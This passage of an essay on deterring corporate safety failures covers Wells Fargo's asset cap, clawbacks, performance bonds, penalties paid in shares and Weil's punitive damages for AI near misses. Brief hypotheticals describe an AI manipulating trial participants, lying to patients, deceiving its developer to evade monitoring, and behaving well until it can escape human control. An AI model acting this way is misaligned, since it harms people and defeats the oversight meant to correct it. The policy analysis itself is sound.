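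Few people understood at first how costly the cap would be. Levitt reports in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* that more analysts raised their ratings of the bank than lowered them in the following months, and that executives expected to finish the required work in about a year. It took them more than seven years. From the end of 2017 to early 2025, other large American banks grew their assets by 18.5% to 141.8%, according to *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* (2025). Levitt puts the missed profits at about $36 billion, nearly 200 times the 2016 fine. That estimate assumes the bank would otherwise have grown in line with its main rivals, which its reputation might have prevented.

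The cap also hurt people outside the bank. When the government launched an emergency loan program for small businesses during the pandemic, Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of the loans before reaching its limit. The Federal Reserve loosened the cap for these loans, but the bank had arranged only about $120 million when the program's first $349 billion ran out. Coffee hoped that taking fines in shares would avoid this kind of overspill.

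The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, after an outside review of the bank's repairs and the Fed's own assessment. The Fed ended the rest of the 2018 order in March 2026, which left the bank with no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

### What the bank's conduct responded to

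The false accounts seem to have become less common before any of the three penalties. Complaints about sales, and the firings that followed, peaked in the last quarter of 2013, when a newspaper reported on the bank's practices in Los Angeles. The bank also slowed the growth of its sales targets that year.

Another measure, the proportion of new accounts into which the customer put more than a trivial sum, fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose to over 95% by 2016.

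Both measures suggest that press exposure did more to reduce the false accounts than a fine three years later, but both are imperfect. The number of firings depends partly on how hard a bank looks for offenders, and Wells Fargo fired people at a faster rate in the first five months of 2016 (483) than in 2015 (960 in the full year). Staff had also sometimes moved customers' own money into false accounts to make them look real.

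The bank abolished its product sales targets for branches five days after the 2016 settlement. The $185 million settlement was small for a company that earned about $22 billion a year, so the publicity was probably a stronger motive than the money.

The cap's effect is clearest in the bank's wider controls. Levitt describes a manager who found a mound of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet, because the bank had no adequate system for checking that staff processed them promptly. Under the cap, the bank hired thousands of people to oversee risk and reviewed its procedures one by one. A panel scored each fix out of 100 and sent back any that scored too low.

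Fines alone had not produced an effort on this scale. Among its other offenses, Wells Fargo charged hundreds of thousands of borrowers for car insurance they did not need, which may have contributed to at least 27,000 repossessions, according to Reg Report's *Fed drops 2018 Wells Fargo enforcement order* (2026). These offenses led to a $1 billion fine and later to more than $2 billion in repayments to customers.

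An asset cap may motivate a company more than a fine because the cost keeps growing until the company fixes the problem. But Karen Petrou, a financial regulation consultant quoted in Campbell's *Wells shed its asset cap*, argues that if Wells Fargo kept failing, its supervisors should have raised the penalty to force quicker action.

The cap has probably made other banks more careful too. In October 2024, Citigroup's chief executive gave a vague answer when an analyst asked whether the bank was under a secret cap, and its shares fell 5% before she could clarify. Investors had learned to fear the penalty by seeing its effect on Wells Fargo. An equity fine would be as unfamiliar at first as the cap was, so the first company to receive one might not have taken the threat seriously.

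### A recovery law for accounting errors

American law already forces listed companies to take back some executive pay, but not for harming the public. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, only its chief executive and chief financial officer must return the bonuses and share-sale profits they received in the 12 months after it published the wrong figures. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, can enforce this.

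The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 called for a broader rule, which the SEC completed in 2022 and stock exchanges began applying in 2023. When a listed company corrects a significant error in its accounts, it must recover the extra pay that its executive officers received because of the error over the previous three financial years. It doesn't matter whether they were to blame, and the company may not insure them against the loss. The amount is

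pay received − pay due on the corrected figures

Suppose an executive's bonus is 1% of profit. If the company reports a profit of $2 billion and the true figure is $1.5 billion, the executive receives $20 million instead of $15 million and owes the $5 million difference. The executive would owe the same amount if the company's product had also killed a thousand people. If the financial statements had been correct, the executive would owe nothing, even with the deaths. The false accounts that Wells Fargo staff opened did not require the bank to correct its financial statements, so this rule would have recovered none of the $180 million.

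Anthropic has had to comply with the rule since it listed in November 2026, but the rule covers very little of the company's pay. It applies only to pay that executive officers receive while the company is listed, and it excludes shares and options that people earn just by staying in their jobs. A safety failure would trigger it only if the accounts were also wrong.

Political pressure now favors simpler rules on pay. Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026) reports that speakers at an SEC panel complained that the clawback requirements were hard to comply with. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) reports that on November 13, 2026, the SEC proposed cutting back what companies must publish about executive pay, though existing disclosure rules stay in force for now. The proposal concerns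 disclosure, not the duty to recover pay, but it moves away from the stricter rules a safety clawback would need.

### Rewards for clawbacks, and the British rules

In March 2023, the US Justice Department began a three-year pilot program that rewarded companies for recovering pay from wrongdoers. A company settling a criminal case could keep whatever it recovered and subtract the same amount from its fine. If it faced a $100 million fine and recovered $10 million, it would pay $90 million and keep the $10 million, for a net cost of $80 million. A company that tried in good faith but failed to recover the pay could still have its fine reduced by up to a quarter of the sum it had sought.

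The amounts were small. Withholding bonuses reduced the chemical company Albemarle's fine by $763,453 in 2023, less than 1% of a criminal penalty of about $98 million. The pilot covered many kinds of crime but not disasters that involved no crime, and its three-year term ran only to March 2026.

British bank rules come closer to a safety clawback. From 2015, regulators required large banks to be able to recover bonuses from senior staff for at least seven years after awarding them. The triggers include misbehavior and serious failures of risk management, so a bank can recover pay even when its accounts are correct. Banks must also delay part of each bonus. But in October 2025, regulators roughly halved that delay for the most senior bankers, to four years, partly to help London compete for staff.

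### Coffee's limit on new share awards

Federal courts can already set conditions for a convicted company through probation. Coffee would have them use this power to bar the company from giving senior executives more than a modest amount of stock during the probation.

This would matter to most chief executives. Shares and options made up about 60% of their pay at large American companies in 2015, and Coffee thinks that such awards can encourage people to break the law. His main example is Valeant, a drug company that bought the rights to medicines without competitors and raised some of their prices by 600% or more. Its chief executive earned no shares if investors' three-year return was below 15%. A return of 44% earned him 814,996 shares, and one of 45% earned him 1,222,494. One more percentage point was therefore worth over 400,000 shares, whatever he had to do to get it. (A single case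 cannot prove that the contract caused the price increases, but it certainly did nothing to discourage them.)

The restriction would affect managers as a group, including those who could not be convicted. Coffee compares it to frankpledge, a medieval English system in which a group answered for the offenses of each member. He argues that managers often know more than prosecutors can prove, and that someone whose pay is at stake has a reason to report a reckless colleague in another department. Courts could be required to find that the company's controls were poor before the restriction applied.

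Coffee anticipates the objection that good managers would leave. He replies that much of their skill is specific to their employer and that other companies may distrust people from a convicted one, though he accepts that a few stars are very mobile. Many AI researchers are more like those stars, since rivals use similar methods and compete hard to hire them. Coffee also worries that defense lawyers would refuse any settlement that includes the restriction, and that prosecutors without the staff to investigate a large company would drop it.

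At Anthropic, a three-year ban on new awards would not affect most of the money. Staff already held options and other awards worth nearly $250 billion at the listing price, and the ban would take none of them.

### Dudley's performance bond

In *Enhancing Financial Stability by Improving Culture in the Financial Services Industry* (2014), William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed that banks give senior managers and other major risk-takers part of their pay as debt owed by the bank. They would receive none of it for five years, and then perhaps a fifth in each of the next five, to allow time for any wrongdoing to come to light. If the bank received a large fine, it would use this money first, and shareholders would pay only the remainder. Dudley compared the arrangement to the security deposit on a rented home.

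People who left the bank could still lose their money in the fund, so resigning would not protect them. If a fine used up the fund, the bank would hold back more of everyone's pay until it was full again. For junior staff with little saved, Dudley suggested a permanent ban from the industry for serious misconduct, because the prospect of losing high future pay would also act as a bond.

The deferred pay is a debt rather than stock because staff who hold stock gain from a successful gamble. Someone owed $10 million gets no more than that if the gamble succeeds, but could lose the money if it fails.

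The imaginary developer's $3 billion precaution shows how much difference a bond could make. Suppose 200 senior people together own 5% of the company and each defer $10 million of pay a year. On Dudley's schedule, the fund eventually levels off at eight years of deferred pay, or $16 billion. Suppose also that courts never fine the company more than the $50 billion it has in cash, and that the precaution lowers the chance of a fine that size by one percentage point.

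| For the 200 senior people together | Shareholders pay the whole fine | The bond pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Their part of the $3 billion cost | $150 million | $150 million |
| What they could lose in a $50 billion fine | $2.5 billion | $17.7 billion |
| Expected saving from the precaution | $25 million | $177 million |
| Net effect on them | −$125 million | +$27 million |

With the bond, the people in charge would choose the precaution, even though the fine is no larger and the precaution still costs the company as a whole more than it saves. Shareholders, who pay for most of the precaution, might therefore object, and they could vote against directors who agreed to the scheme.

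A bond changes who pays a fine but not how large it is. The $138 million that Anthropic could owe under the European rules would use up less than 1% of a $16 billion fund. The bond therefore works only if fines are much larger, or if a rule requires some of the money to be forfeited after a serious safety failure even when no court sets a fine.

It could also give staff a reason to keep quiet. Dudley expected people to report problems early, while they were still small and cheap. But reporting a serious problem that has already happened may cost every senior colleague millions of dollars. A better version would let whoever reported the problem keep their money, and take less from everyone else if the company discloses it before a regulator finds out.

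### Do clawbacks make people more careful?

Most clawbacks cover accounting, so most research on them does too. In a 2015 article in *The Accounting Review*, Lilian Chan and three co-authors studied companies that had adopted clawbacks voluntarily. After adopting them, these companies used fewer bookkeeping tricks to raise their reported profits, but cut more real spending, such as research, for the same purpose. The total amount of manipulation did not fall, because managers had switched to a method that could not trigger a clawback.

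An AI developer's staff might do something similar. If a clawback applied whenever the company reported a safety incident, managers would have a reason to define incidents narrowly. If it applied when a test found a dangerous ability, they would have a reason to test less. Staff should therefore lose more pay for hiding or avoiding a test than for a bad result.

In a laboratory experiment published by the Bank of England, Qun Harris and colleagues had people choose between safer and riskier projects to earn a bonus. Those whose bonus could later be taken away tended to take less risk, but the effect weakened when they had to outperform other participants to get a bonus. Students choosing imaginary projects are a poor stand-in for executives, but the weaker effect under competition is worrying for an industry in which companies race to release the best model.

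The study of New England bankers is better evidence that personal losses matter, because the bankers could lose their own property, including their homes. A clawback, however, takes only what the employer has paid.

Clawbacks may also make hiring more expensive. If a job offer includes $10 million in stock with a 5% chance of losing all of it, the stock is worth $9.5 million on average, and the company would need to offer about $10.5 million to match a rival with no clawback. This could push people toward careless developers that do not use clawbacks. Clawbacks would have the opposite effect only if a law applied the same rule to every developer, because a careful company with a 1% risk would then need to add just $0.1 million or so.

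### Staff stock at AI developers

Clawbacks could be much larger at a frontier developer than at Wells Fargo. The $180 million the bank took back is less than 0.1% of the $250 billion in stock held by Anthropic's staff. But even all of that stock would cover only 5% of the hypothetical $5,000 billion catastrophe, so taking it is a way to influence decisions rather than to compensate victims.

Canceling the stock would not pay victims anything. If Anthropic canceled a tenth of its staff's options and awards, its fully diluted share count would fall from 16.2 billion to about 15.9 billion. Each remaining share would be worth about 1.8% more, so the benefit would go to the other owners, including Amazon and Google. A law could instead require the company to give a victims' fund as many new shares as it canceled. Those shares would be worth nearly $25 billion at the listing price, and replacing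 the canceled shares this way would not dilute the outside shareholders.

The contract that grants the stock has to allow the company to cancel it. OpenAI has had such terms. In May 2024, Vox reported that its exit documents threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after a public outcry and said it had never taken anyone's vested equity. A similar clause could punish someone for concealing a dangerous test result, but the OpenAI case is a reason not to let the company's managers decide when to use it. An outside panel could decide instead, with a rule that no employee can lose stock for warning a regulator or the public.

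A company usually cannot add a clause for taking back pay to awards it has already made unless the holder agrees. It can add one to new awards, or ask for consent in exchange for something staff want, such as permission to sell some shares early. The longer a developer waits, the more of their stock staff will have already sold. Even a well-written clause would not affect Anthropic's trustees, because they have no stock to lose.

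A growth cap could reach them, because slowing the company affects its mission as well as its profits. It might also work on founders who care more about winning the race than about money, whom Trout doubted financial penalties would deter. A regulator could stop a developer from releasing models more capable than its current ones until an outside reviewer had approved its safety controls. But a rival with worse controls might take the lead during the review. Anthropic could go on selling its existing models, as Wells Fargo went on taking deposits, but it would still owe an average of nearly $18 billion a quarter over the next year for computing power and infrastructure. Some of that would be for models it could not release.

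## A near miss at an AI developer, worked through with numbers

PG&E's owners gave up shares, and Wells Fargo's executives lost pay, only after people had been hurt. A developer that had caused a catastrophe might have little value left to take. So for the imaginary developer, worth $1,000 billion with $50 billion in cash, the timing of a penalty matters at least as much as whether the developer pays in cash or shares.

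### After the catastrophe

Suppose one of the developer's models helps a terrorist do $5,000 billion of harm. Customers leave, governments halt the developer's releases, and its value falls from $1,000 billion to $200 billion. The owners have lost $800 billion before any court hears a case. If a court then gives every share to a victims' fund, the owners lose the last $200 billion and the victims get 4% of what they are owed.

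Most of the deterrence comes from the fall in the developer's value after a catastrophe. The $3 billion precaution cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, so it saves the owners an expected $8 billion (1% of $800 billion) even if no court penalizes them. The threat of losing the remaining $200 billion adds only $2 billion. The penalty therefore changes the decision only for precautions that cost between $8 billion and $10 billion, although society would gain from any that cost less than $50 billion.

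The split between the two losses could be different. If customers had no other supplier, the company might keep most of its value, leaving more for a court to take. But the owners could not lose more than $1,000 billion in total.

Waiting for a judgment is also dangerous because a developer facing ruin may "gamble for resurrection" by racing even faster, as Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A founder deep in debt has the same incentive, but if the developer's gamble failed, victims rather than lenders would bear most of the loss.

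A court could reduce this temptation by quickly giving victims shares in the company instead of a claim for a fixed sum, but the value of their compensation would then depend on the share price, as it did for PG&E's victims.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. It sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. This would work for a $20 billion disaster, which the developer could pay for in cash, but for a $5 trillion one it would be limited by what the developer can pay, like any other penalty imposed after the harm.

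### Weil's charge for the risk

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make developers pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the risk they took. His example in *Your AI Breaks It?* is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer was lucky, because it could not have known that the misbehavior would be so limited.

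The patients would receive compensatory damages, which cover the harm they suffered. Weil would add punitive damages, which are any sum beyond that, equal to the expected harm that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. He gives a formula for each plaintiff's part in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

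N is the expected uncollectable harm at the time of release. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected compensation for everyone the system harms. E<sub>P</sub> measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure across all injuries. If precautions that halved the plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2.

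Without the precaution, the imaginary developer's model had a 1-in-50 chance, at the time of release, of causing the catastrophe. N is then 2% of $5,000 billion, or $100 billion. (Strictly, Weil leaves out harm for which victims could collect damages. If they could collect $200 billion after the catastrophe, N would be $96 billion.) The $100 billion charge is twice the developer's cash but 10% of its value, so the developer could pay it by issuing 11.1% more shares.

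The charge would be $50 billion if the developer had taken the precaution. Taking it saves the developer $50 billion, the full benefit to society, compared with $10 billion under a penalty that comes after the catastrophe. The charge also rewards precautions that make a disaster smaller. If the developer also built the containment system that cuts the harm to $2,000 billion, the charge would fall from $50 billion to $20 billion. Ordinary liability gave it no reason to build that system.

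The last part of the formula matters because a developer might prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk in place. For example, it could block its system from lying to patients without fixing the cause of the lying. Weil concedes this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would address it by giving E<sub>P</sub> heavy weight. Suppose two groups of patients suffer equal injuries, one because the system deceived them (E<sub>P</sub> = 1) and the other because it made an ordinary dosing error (E<sub>P</sub> = 0.2). The first group would get about $83 billion of the $100 billion, and the second about $17 billion.

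### How rare near misses can be

The $100 billion charge is right only if a near miss is discovered for every release this risky. Each release has a 1-in-50 chance of catastrophe, so there would be 50 known near misses per catastrophe on average. If only half of those near misses were discovered, the charge for each would have to double. In general, the charge should equal the harm divided by the number of known near misses per catastrophe.

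| Known near misses per catastrophe | Charge for each | Part of the company | New shares (one billion exist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5 billion | 0.5% | 5 million |
| 50 | $100 billion | 10% | 111 million |
| 25 | $200 billion | 20% | 250 million |
| 10 | $500 billion | 50% | 1 billion |
| 5 | $1,000 billion | All of it | No number is enough |

The developer could pay in cash if there were at least 100 known near misses per catastrophe. It could pay in shares if there were more than five, which is the strongest argument for combining Weil's idea with Coffee's. Weil thinks that punitive damages work well with 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe and probably not with ten. With shares, ten might be enough in principle, although a court would have to take half of a company that had not yet caused a disaster.

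Weil's formula makes this adjustment only if C<sub>T</sub> means the harm expected at release, which is how he defines it. If half of such releases lead to an accident, the expected harm is half the harm in an actual accident, so the charge doubles. But he also suggests measuring the harm the system has actually done. The charge would then stay at $100 billion however rare accidents were, and the developer would pay only $50 billion on average for $100 billion of risk.

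Nobody knows how many near misses to expect, since no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind. Near misses may also become rarer as models improve. Weil notes that a system more aware of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control.

### Who decides that the chance was 1 in 50?

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says he expects each side to bring expert witnesses and a jury to choose between them. The experts could test the model and estimate, for each route to a catastrophe, the chance that the model was capable of it and the chance that it would take that route if it could. Multiplying the two chances together and by the harm, then adding up the routes, gives a minimum for N, because there may be routes that nobody thought of.

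The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have at release. Weil warns against raising the estimate just because an accident happened, though he accepts that the way a system failed can show what its developer should have known.

He does not think juries need to be precise, as long as their errors are not biased in one direction. But estimates of small probabilities are often wrong by a multiple, such as ten times too high or too low. If the correct probability is 2% and juries are equally likely to settle on 0.2%, 2% or 20%, the charges would be $10 billion, $100 billion and $1,000 billion, for an average of $370 billion. Although the errors look balanced, the developer would expect to pay almost four times the correct amount, and one jury in three would take the whole company.

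Legislators could limit the jury's discretion by writing a formula into law. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one in which damages rise with the number of warning signs present from a checklist, such as a system improving itself. Weil finds this formula fairly arbitrary and points out that many of the items would not have a yes-or-no answer. But he would support a fixed formula if its inputs were easier to estimate than the ones he uses.

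In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout also objects that accidents closely related to the largest risks may be hard to find, and he doubts that charges based on them would show developers clearly enough what to fix. A charge that arrives years after a release, in a case about drug side effects, is indeed an indirect way for engineers to learn that their security is weak.

### What American courts allow

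American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil thinks judges are unlikely to drop this rule and that legislation is the more promising route. Ramakrishnan is less pessimistic about flagrant cases, arguing that a developer would invite punitive damages under the existing rules if it released a dangerous model and then claimed it had no way to reduce the danger.

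The Constitution also limits the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Due Process Clause. If the injured patients were owed $300 million, nine times that would be $2.7 billion, less than 3% of the $100 billion charge. The developer could pay that in cash and would not need to pay in shares.

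*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) also bars juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people who are not part of the case, and the people a catastrophe would have killed were not injured. But the Supreme Court has sometimes considered harm that never occurred. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the other side far more. Weil says there is no precedent for basing the calculation on risks that never came about, and $100 billion would go well beyond *TXO*.

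He thinks a statute might answer part of the constitutional objection, because it would warn developers in advance. A statute could also replace punitive damages with a penalty paid to a fund. Courts would probably test that penalty against the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. Paying a fund would avoid a strange result of the formula, under which 300 patients who sued would share $100 billion, or about $333 million each, for a risk that almost everyone else had also faced.

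### Reasons to hide an incident, or not to look for one

A large charge for near misses gives a developer a strong reason to keep them secret. In 1994 the law professor Jennifer Arlen pointed out that a company produces evidence against itself by policing itself, so a bigger fine can lead it to police itself less.

Suppose an incident that the developer conceals has a 25% chance of coming out anyway. By Coffee's rule, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed four times the $100 billion charge, or 40% of the company, to make reporting cheaper than concealment. If the chance of discovery were below 10%, even taking the whole company would not be enough. A law could halve the charge for developers that report, which would lower the threshold to $200 billion, but they would then pay for only half of the risk they had created.

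Existing reporting rules are far too weak to counter the incentive to hide such an incident. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but the maximum penalty for a first failure to report is $1 million, and a $100 billion charge for the incident itself would be 100,000 times that. Developers could also settle quietly with the victims. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* observes that outsiders cannot tell whether a company that does not sue has recovered its losses privately. The imaginary developer could offer its patients ten times their $300 million in losses and still save $97 billion.

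The developer could also avoid learning about incidents. Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially worrying in AI, because society depends on developers to discover what their models can do. He suggests that legislators consider extra damages for developers that do not take reasonable steps to find and disclose harmful incidents, or that do not hire independent evaluators. Directors and officers could also be personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not used such evaluators. But he doubts these changes would be enough, and wants outsiders to have the legal power to check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong.

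That power would also help an equity penalty, which cannot work if nobody knows about the incident. But paying in shares could discourage whistleblowers, as Dudley's bond might, because a report that led to a 10% penalty would cost every colleague who holds stock a tenth of its value.

### Owners who think they are in a race

An article in Lawfare lists the race between developers, alongside the judgment-proof problem, as a main cause of underinvestment in safety. Suppose the imaginary developer's founders believe that the first company to build a certain kind of model will be worth $10,000 billion and the others $500 billion each. If they rush, they have a 50% chance of being first. Taking the precaution would delay them and cut that chance to 40%. Assume a near miss is certain to come to light, so the charge is $100 billion if they rush and $50 billion if they are careful.

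| How the developer pays | Founders' estimate of the owners' stake if they rush | Their estimate if they take the precaution | Advantage of rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash (borrowing if necessary) | $5,150 billion | $4,247 billion | $903 billion |
| Shares (10% or 5% of the company) | $4,725 billion | $4,082 billion | $643 billion |

They rush in both cases. But shares reduce the advantage of rushing, because the court values the company at its market price of $1,000 billion while the founders think it is worth about five times as much. A court that takes 10% of the company believes it has taken $100 billion, whereas the founders believe they have lost $525 billion. Owners who are too optimistic about their company therefore suffer more from a penalty in shares than from the same penalty in cash. (Owners who secretly thought the shares were overpriced would prefer to pay in shares.)

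These founders would change their minds only if the penalty were about three times larger, at 31% for rushing and half that for taking care. Applying it to their rivals as well would not solve the problem, because if the rivals were careful, rushing would raise the developer's chance of winning from 50% to perhaps 60%, which is just as tempting. A rule requiring every developer to take the precaution would leave the chance at 50% and cost this one only $3 billion. For developers in a close race, such a rule would therefore be better than a penalty, if regulators knew which precaution to require and could also bind foreign rivals.

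Some owners may not believe in the danger at all, and someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible won't expect many near misses or large charges. In the AXRP interview, Weil uses Meta as an example because its AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not take the risk of extinction seriously. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls a related problem the winner's curse. In a race, the developer most likely to go ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger.

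Weil's answer is to require insurance, so that a developer has to persuade a more cautious company that its model is safe. But as he understands it, policies tend to cover only up to around $10 billion, a tenth of the charge for this near miss. The insurer would have a reason to examine the model, but not to consider the other $90 billion.

### Setting the shares aside in advance

Nobody seems to have proposed that AI developers pay for safety failures in shares. Weil was still presenting a plan based on strict liability, insurance and punitive damages in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026). (Senator Sanders's tax in stock is not a penalty.)

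A law could still require developers to set shares aside before anything goes wrong. A neutral agent could hold 111 million new shares in escrow and pass them to a fund after a defined incident. Alternatively, the fund could hold warrants to buy 111 million shares at a fixed price, usable only after such an incident. Intel's deal with the US government includes both escrow and warrants, though for other purposes.

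If the purchase price is close to zero, warrants give the fund the same 10% of the company as escrowed shares, but the developer does not have to issue shares until they are needed. A higher price changes who pays, and the table compares what the fund would gain if the warrants were priced at $1,000, the value of a share before the incident.

| Value of the company when the fund sells | Escrowed shares, or warrants priced near zero | Warrants priced at $1,000 |
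|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| $1,000 billion | $100 billion | Nothing |
| $10,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $900 billion |

Warrants with a $1,000 exercise price suit a near miss in a race better than a disaster. They take money from owners only if the company becomes far more valuable, which is the outcome the founders were willing to gamble for. After a disaster, they would be useless for compensating victims because they are worth nothing when the share price has collapsed.

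Both designs avoid some of the problems of a penalty that a court sets later. Legislators would set the percentage once, so juries would not have to estimate a probability in each case. The developer would already have authorized enough shares, which AIG had not done. Investors could account for the penalty in the share price from the start, if they could tell careful developers from careless ones.

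The drawback of this simplicity is that every developer with an incident would lose the same 10%, whether it had run a 1% or a 2% risk of catastrophe. A precaution would reduce a developer's expected penalty only if it made incidents less common, so a containment system that limited the damage from a catastrophe might not reduce it at all. A penalty with several steps, based on how well the developer had prepared, would restore some of the reward for precautions but also bring back some of the disputes.

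Much depends on how the law defines an incident. The Future of Life Institute's thresholds are fairly easy to check, but they apply only after 100 people have died or something comparable has happened, so a developer whose model killed 99 could escape the whole penalty. Trout's definition covers events that cause or "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses, which includes near misses but brings back the dispute over probability.

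New York's definition of a critical safety incident falls between the two. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) count only if the theft leads to death or injury. The definition would therefore exclude the theft of a dangerous model that the thief has not yet used, although that may be the most serious near miss of all. The bill sensibly excludes a fall in share value from its measure of property damage. Otherwise, news that a penalty was likely could reduce share value by $1 billion and help trigger the penalty.

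Any list of incidents will also favor harms that are easy to count. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) warns that threshold-based frameworks tend to miss diffuse harms that build up gradually. This matters less for a penalty aimed at sudden catastrophes, but a model that slowly weakened many companies' security might never reach a threshold on any single day.

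Someone would also have to rule on borderline cases. If they decided that the penalty applied, the developer would lose $100 billion and the fund would gain it, so neither should have a say in choosing the judges.

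## Nuclear power: sharing the harm no single company can pay

Even if a court took every share of the imaginary developer at its full value of $1 trillion, the money would cover only a fifth of a $5 trillion catastrophe. Any more money would have to come from insurers, taxpayers or other companies. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private nuclear power, can draw on all three.

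### Who pays after a nuclear accident

The act limits how much reactor operators can owe the public. In return, they must guarantee money up to that limit and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defenses.

Private insurers pay first for damage from a nuclear accident. The United States has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), and each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

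If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator in the country pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. This joint charge covers 95 reactors, because the owners of a closed one at San Onofre in California still take part. Insurance and the joint charge together come to

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.158 billion ≈ $15.5 billion

A 5% surcharge can raise the total compensation available after a nuclear accident to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims, and the act doesn't specify a source for the money.

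The joint charge would also take nearly seven years to collect in full, because operators pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor so that one company's accident does not ruin the others. It might not be enough, either. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident in the United States, with three reactors failing at one site, would be limited to $47.8 billion.

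No American accident has yet triggered the joint charge, so nobody knows how well it would work. The worst accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. They paid quickly, advancing living expenses to families who had left the area.

### Do nuclear operators watch each other?

The owner of a single reactor pays one ninety-fifth of the joint charge whether its own plant fails or someone else's does. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) therefore objects that pooling gives operators no reason to consider the particular dangers of their own plants. That is slightly overstated, since an operator whose reactor melts down also loses the reactor, but the charge by itself gives a small owner little reason to be careful.

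Operators watch each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded nine months after Three Mile Island. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that INPO had inspected plants more than 1,200 times by 2010. INPO's president graded the plants from one to five and showed the grades to all the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, a practice one executive called "management by embarrassment".

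INPO's inspections can lead to managers losing their jobs, not just to embarrassment. After repeated inspections found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, an industry panel harshly criticized the owner's senior managers, and the board pushed them into early retirement. The new managers made the changes INPO wanted, and the plant became safer and more reliable. Insurance adds to the pressure because, as Trout notes, the utilities' jointly owned insurer requires its members to belong to INPO.

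It is harder to say how much safer INPO has made the industry. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer after 1979, especially at the plants most prone to them, but ownership also passed to fewer and more experienced companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after utilities sold reactors to independent companies whose prices were not regulated. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) found a much smaller effect after correcting problems in Hausman's data and methods.

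The commentator Jack Devanney credits the joint charge with creating INPO, because it made operators insure each other. Taylor and Wolak instead stress the fear that one accident could close every plant. One chief executive said at the time, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

These figures support Taylor and Wolak's argument. At the prices they give for 2012, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn roughly $315 million a year above its running costs. The full joint charge of $166 million is about half a year of that income, whereas a forced closure would end the income permanently.

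AI developers may have a similar fear. Trout expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. But Taylor and Wolak point out that banks worried less about being shut down than nuclear operators did, because the economy cannot do without banks, while electricity has other sources. If AI becomes as hard to give up as banking, developers will need a financial reason to watch each other.

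INPO's secrecy would be a drawback for any penalty paid in shares. INPO once sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but it toned them down to avoid alarming anyone. It now sends each report only to the plant's owner, which makes the discussion franker but leaves investors unable to learn from the reports which companies are careless.

### Making AI developers pay for each other's disasters

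Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the others should cover the rest. He borrows the idea from state funds that make insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor. (California's wildfire fund pools utilities' money in a similar way, but they pay in beforehand.)

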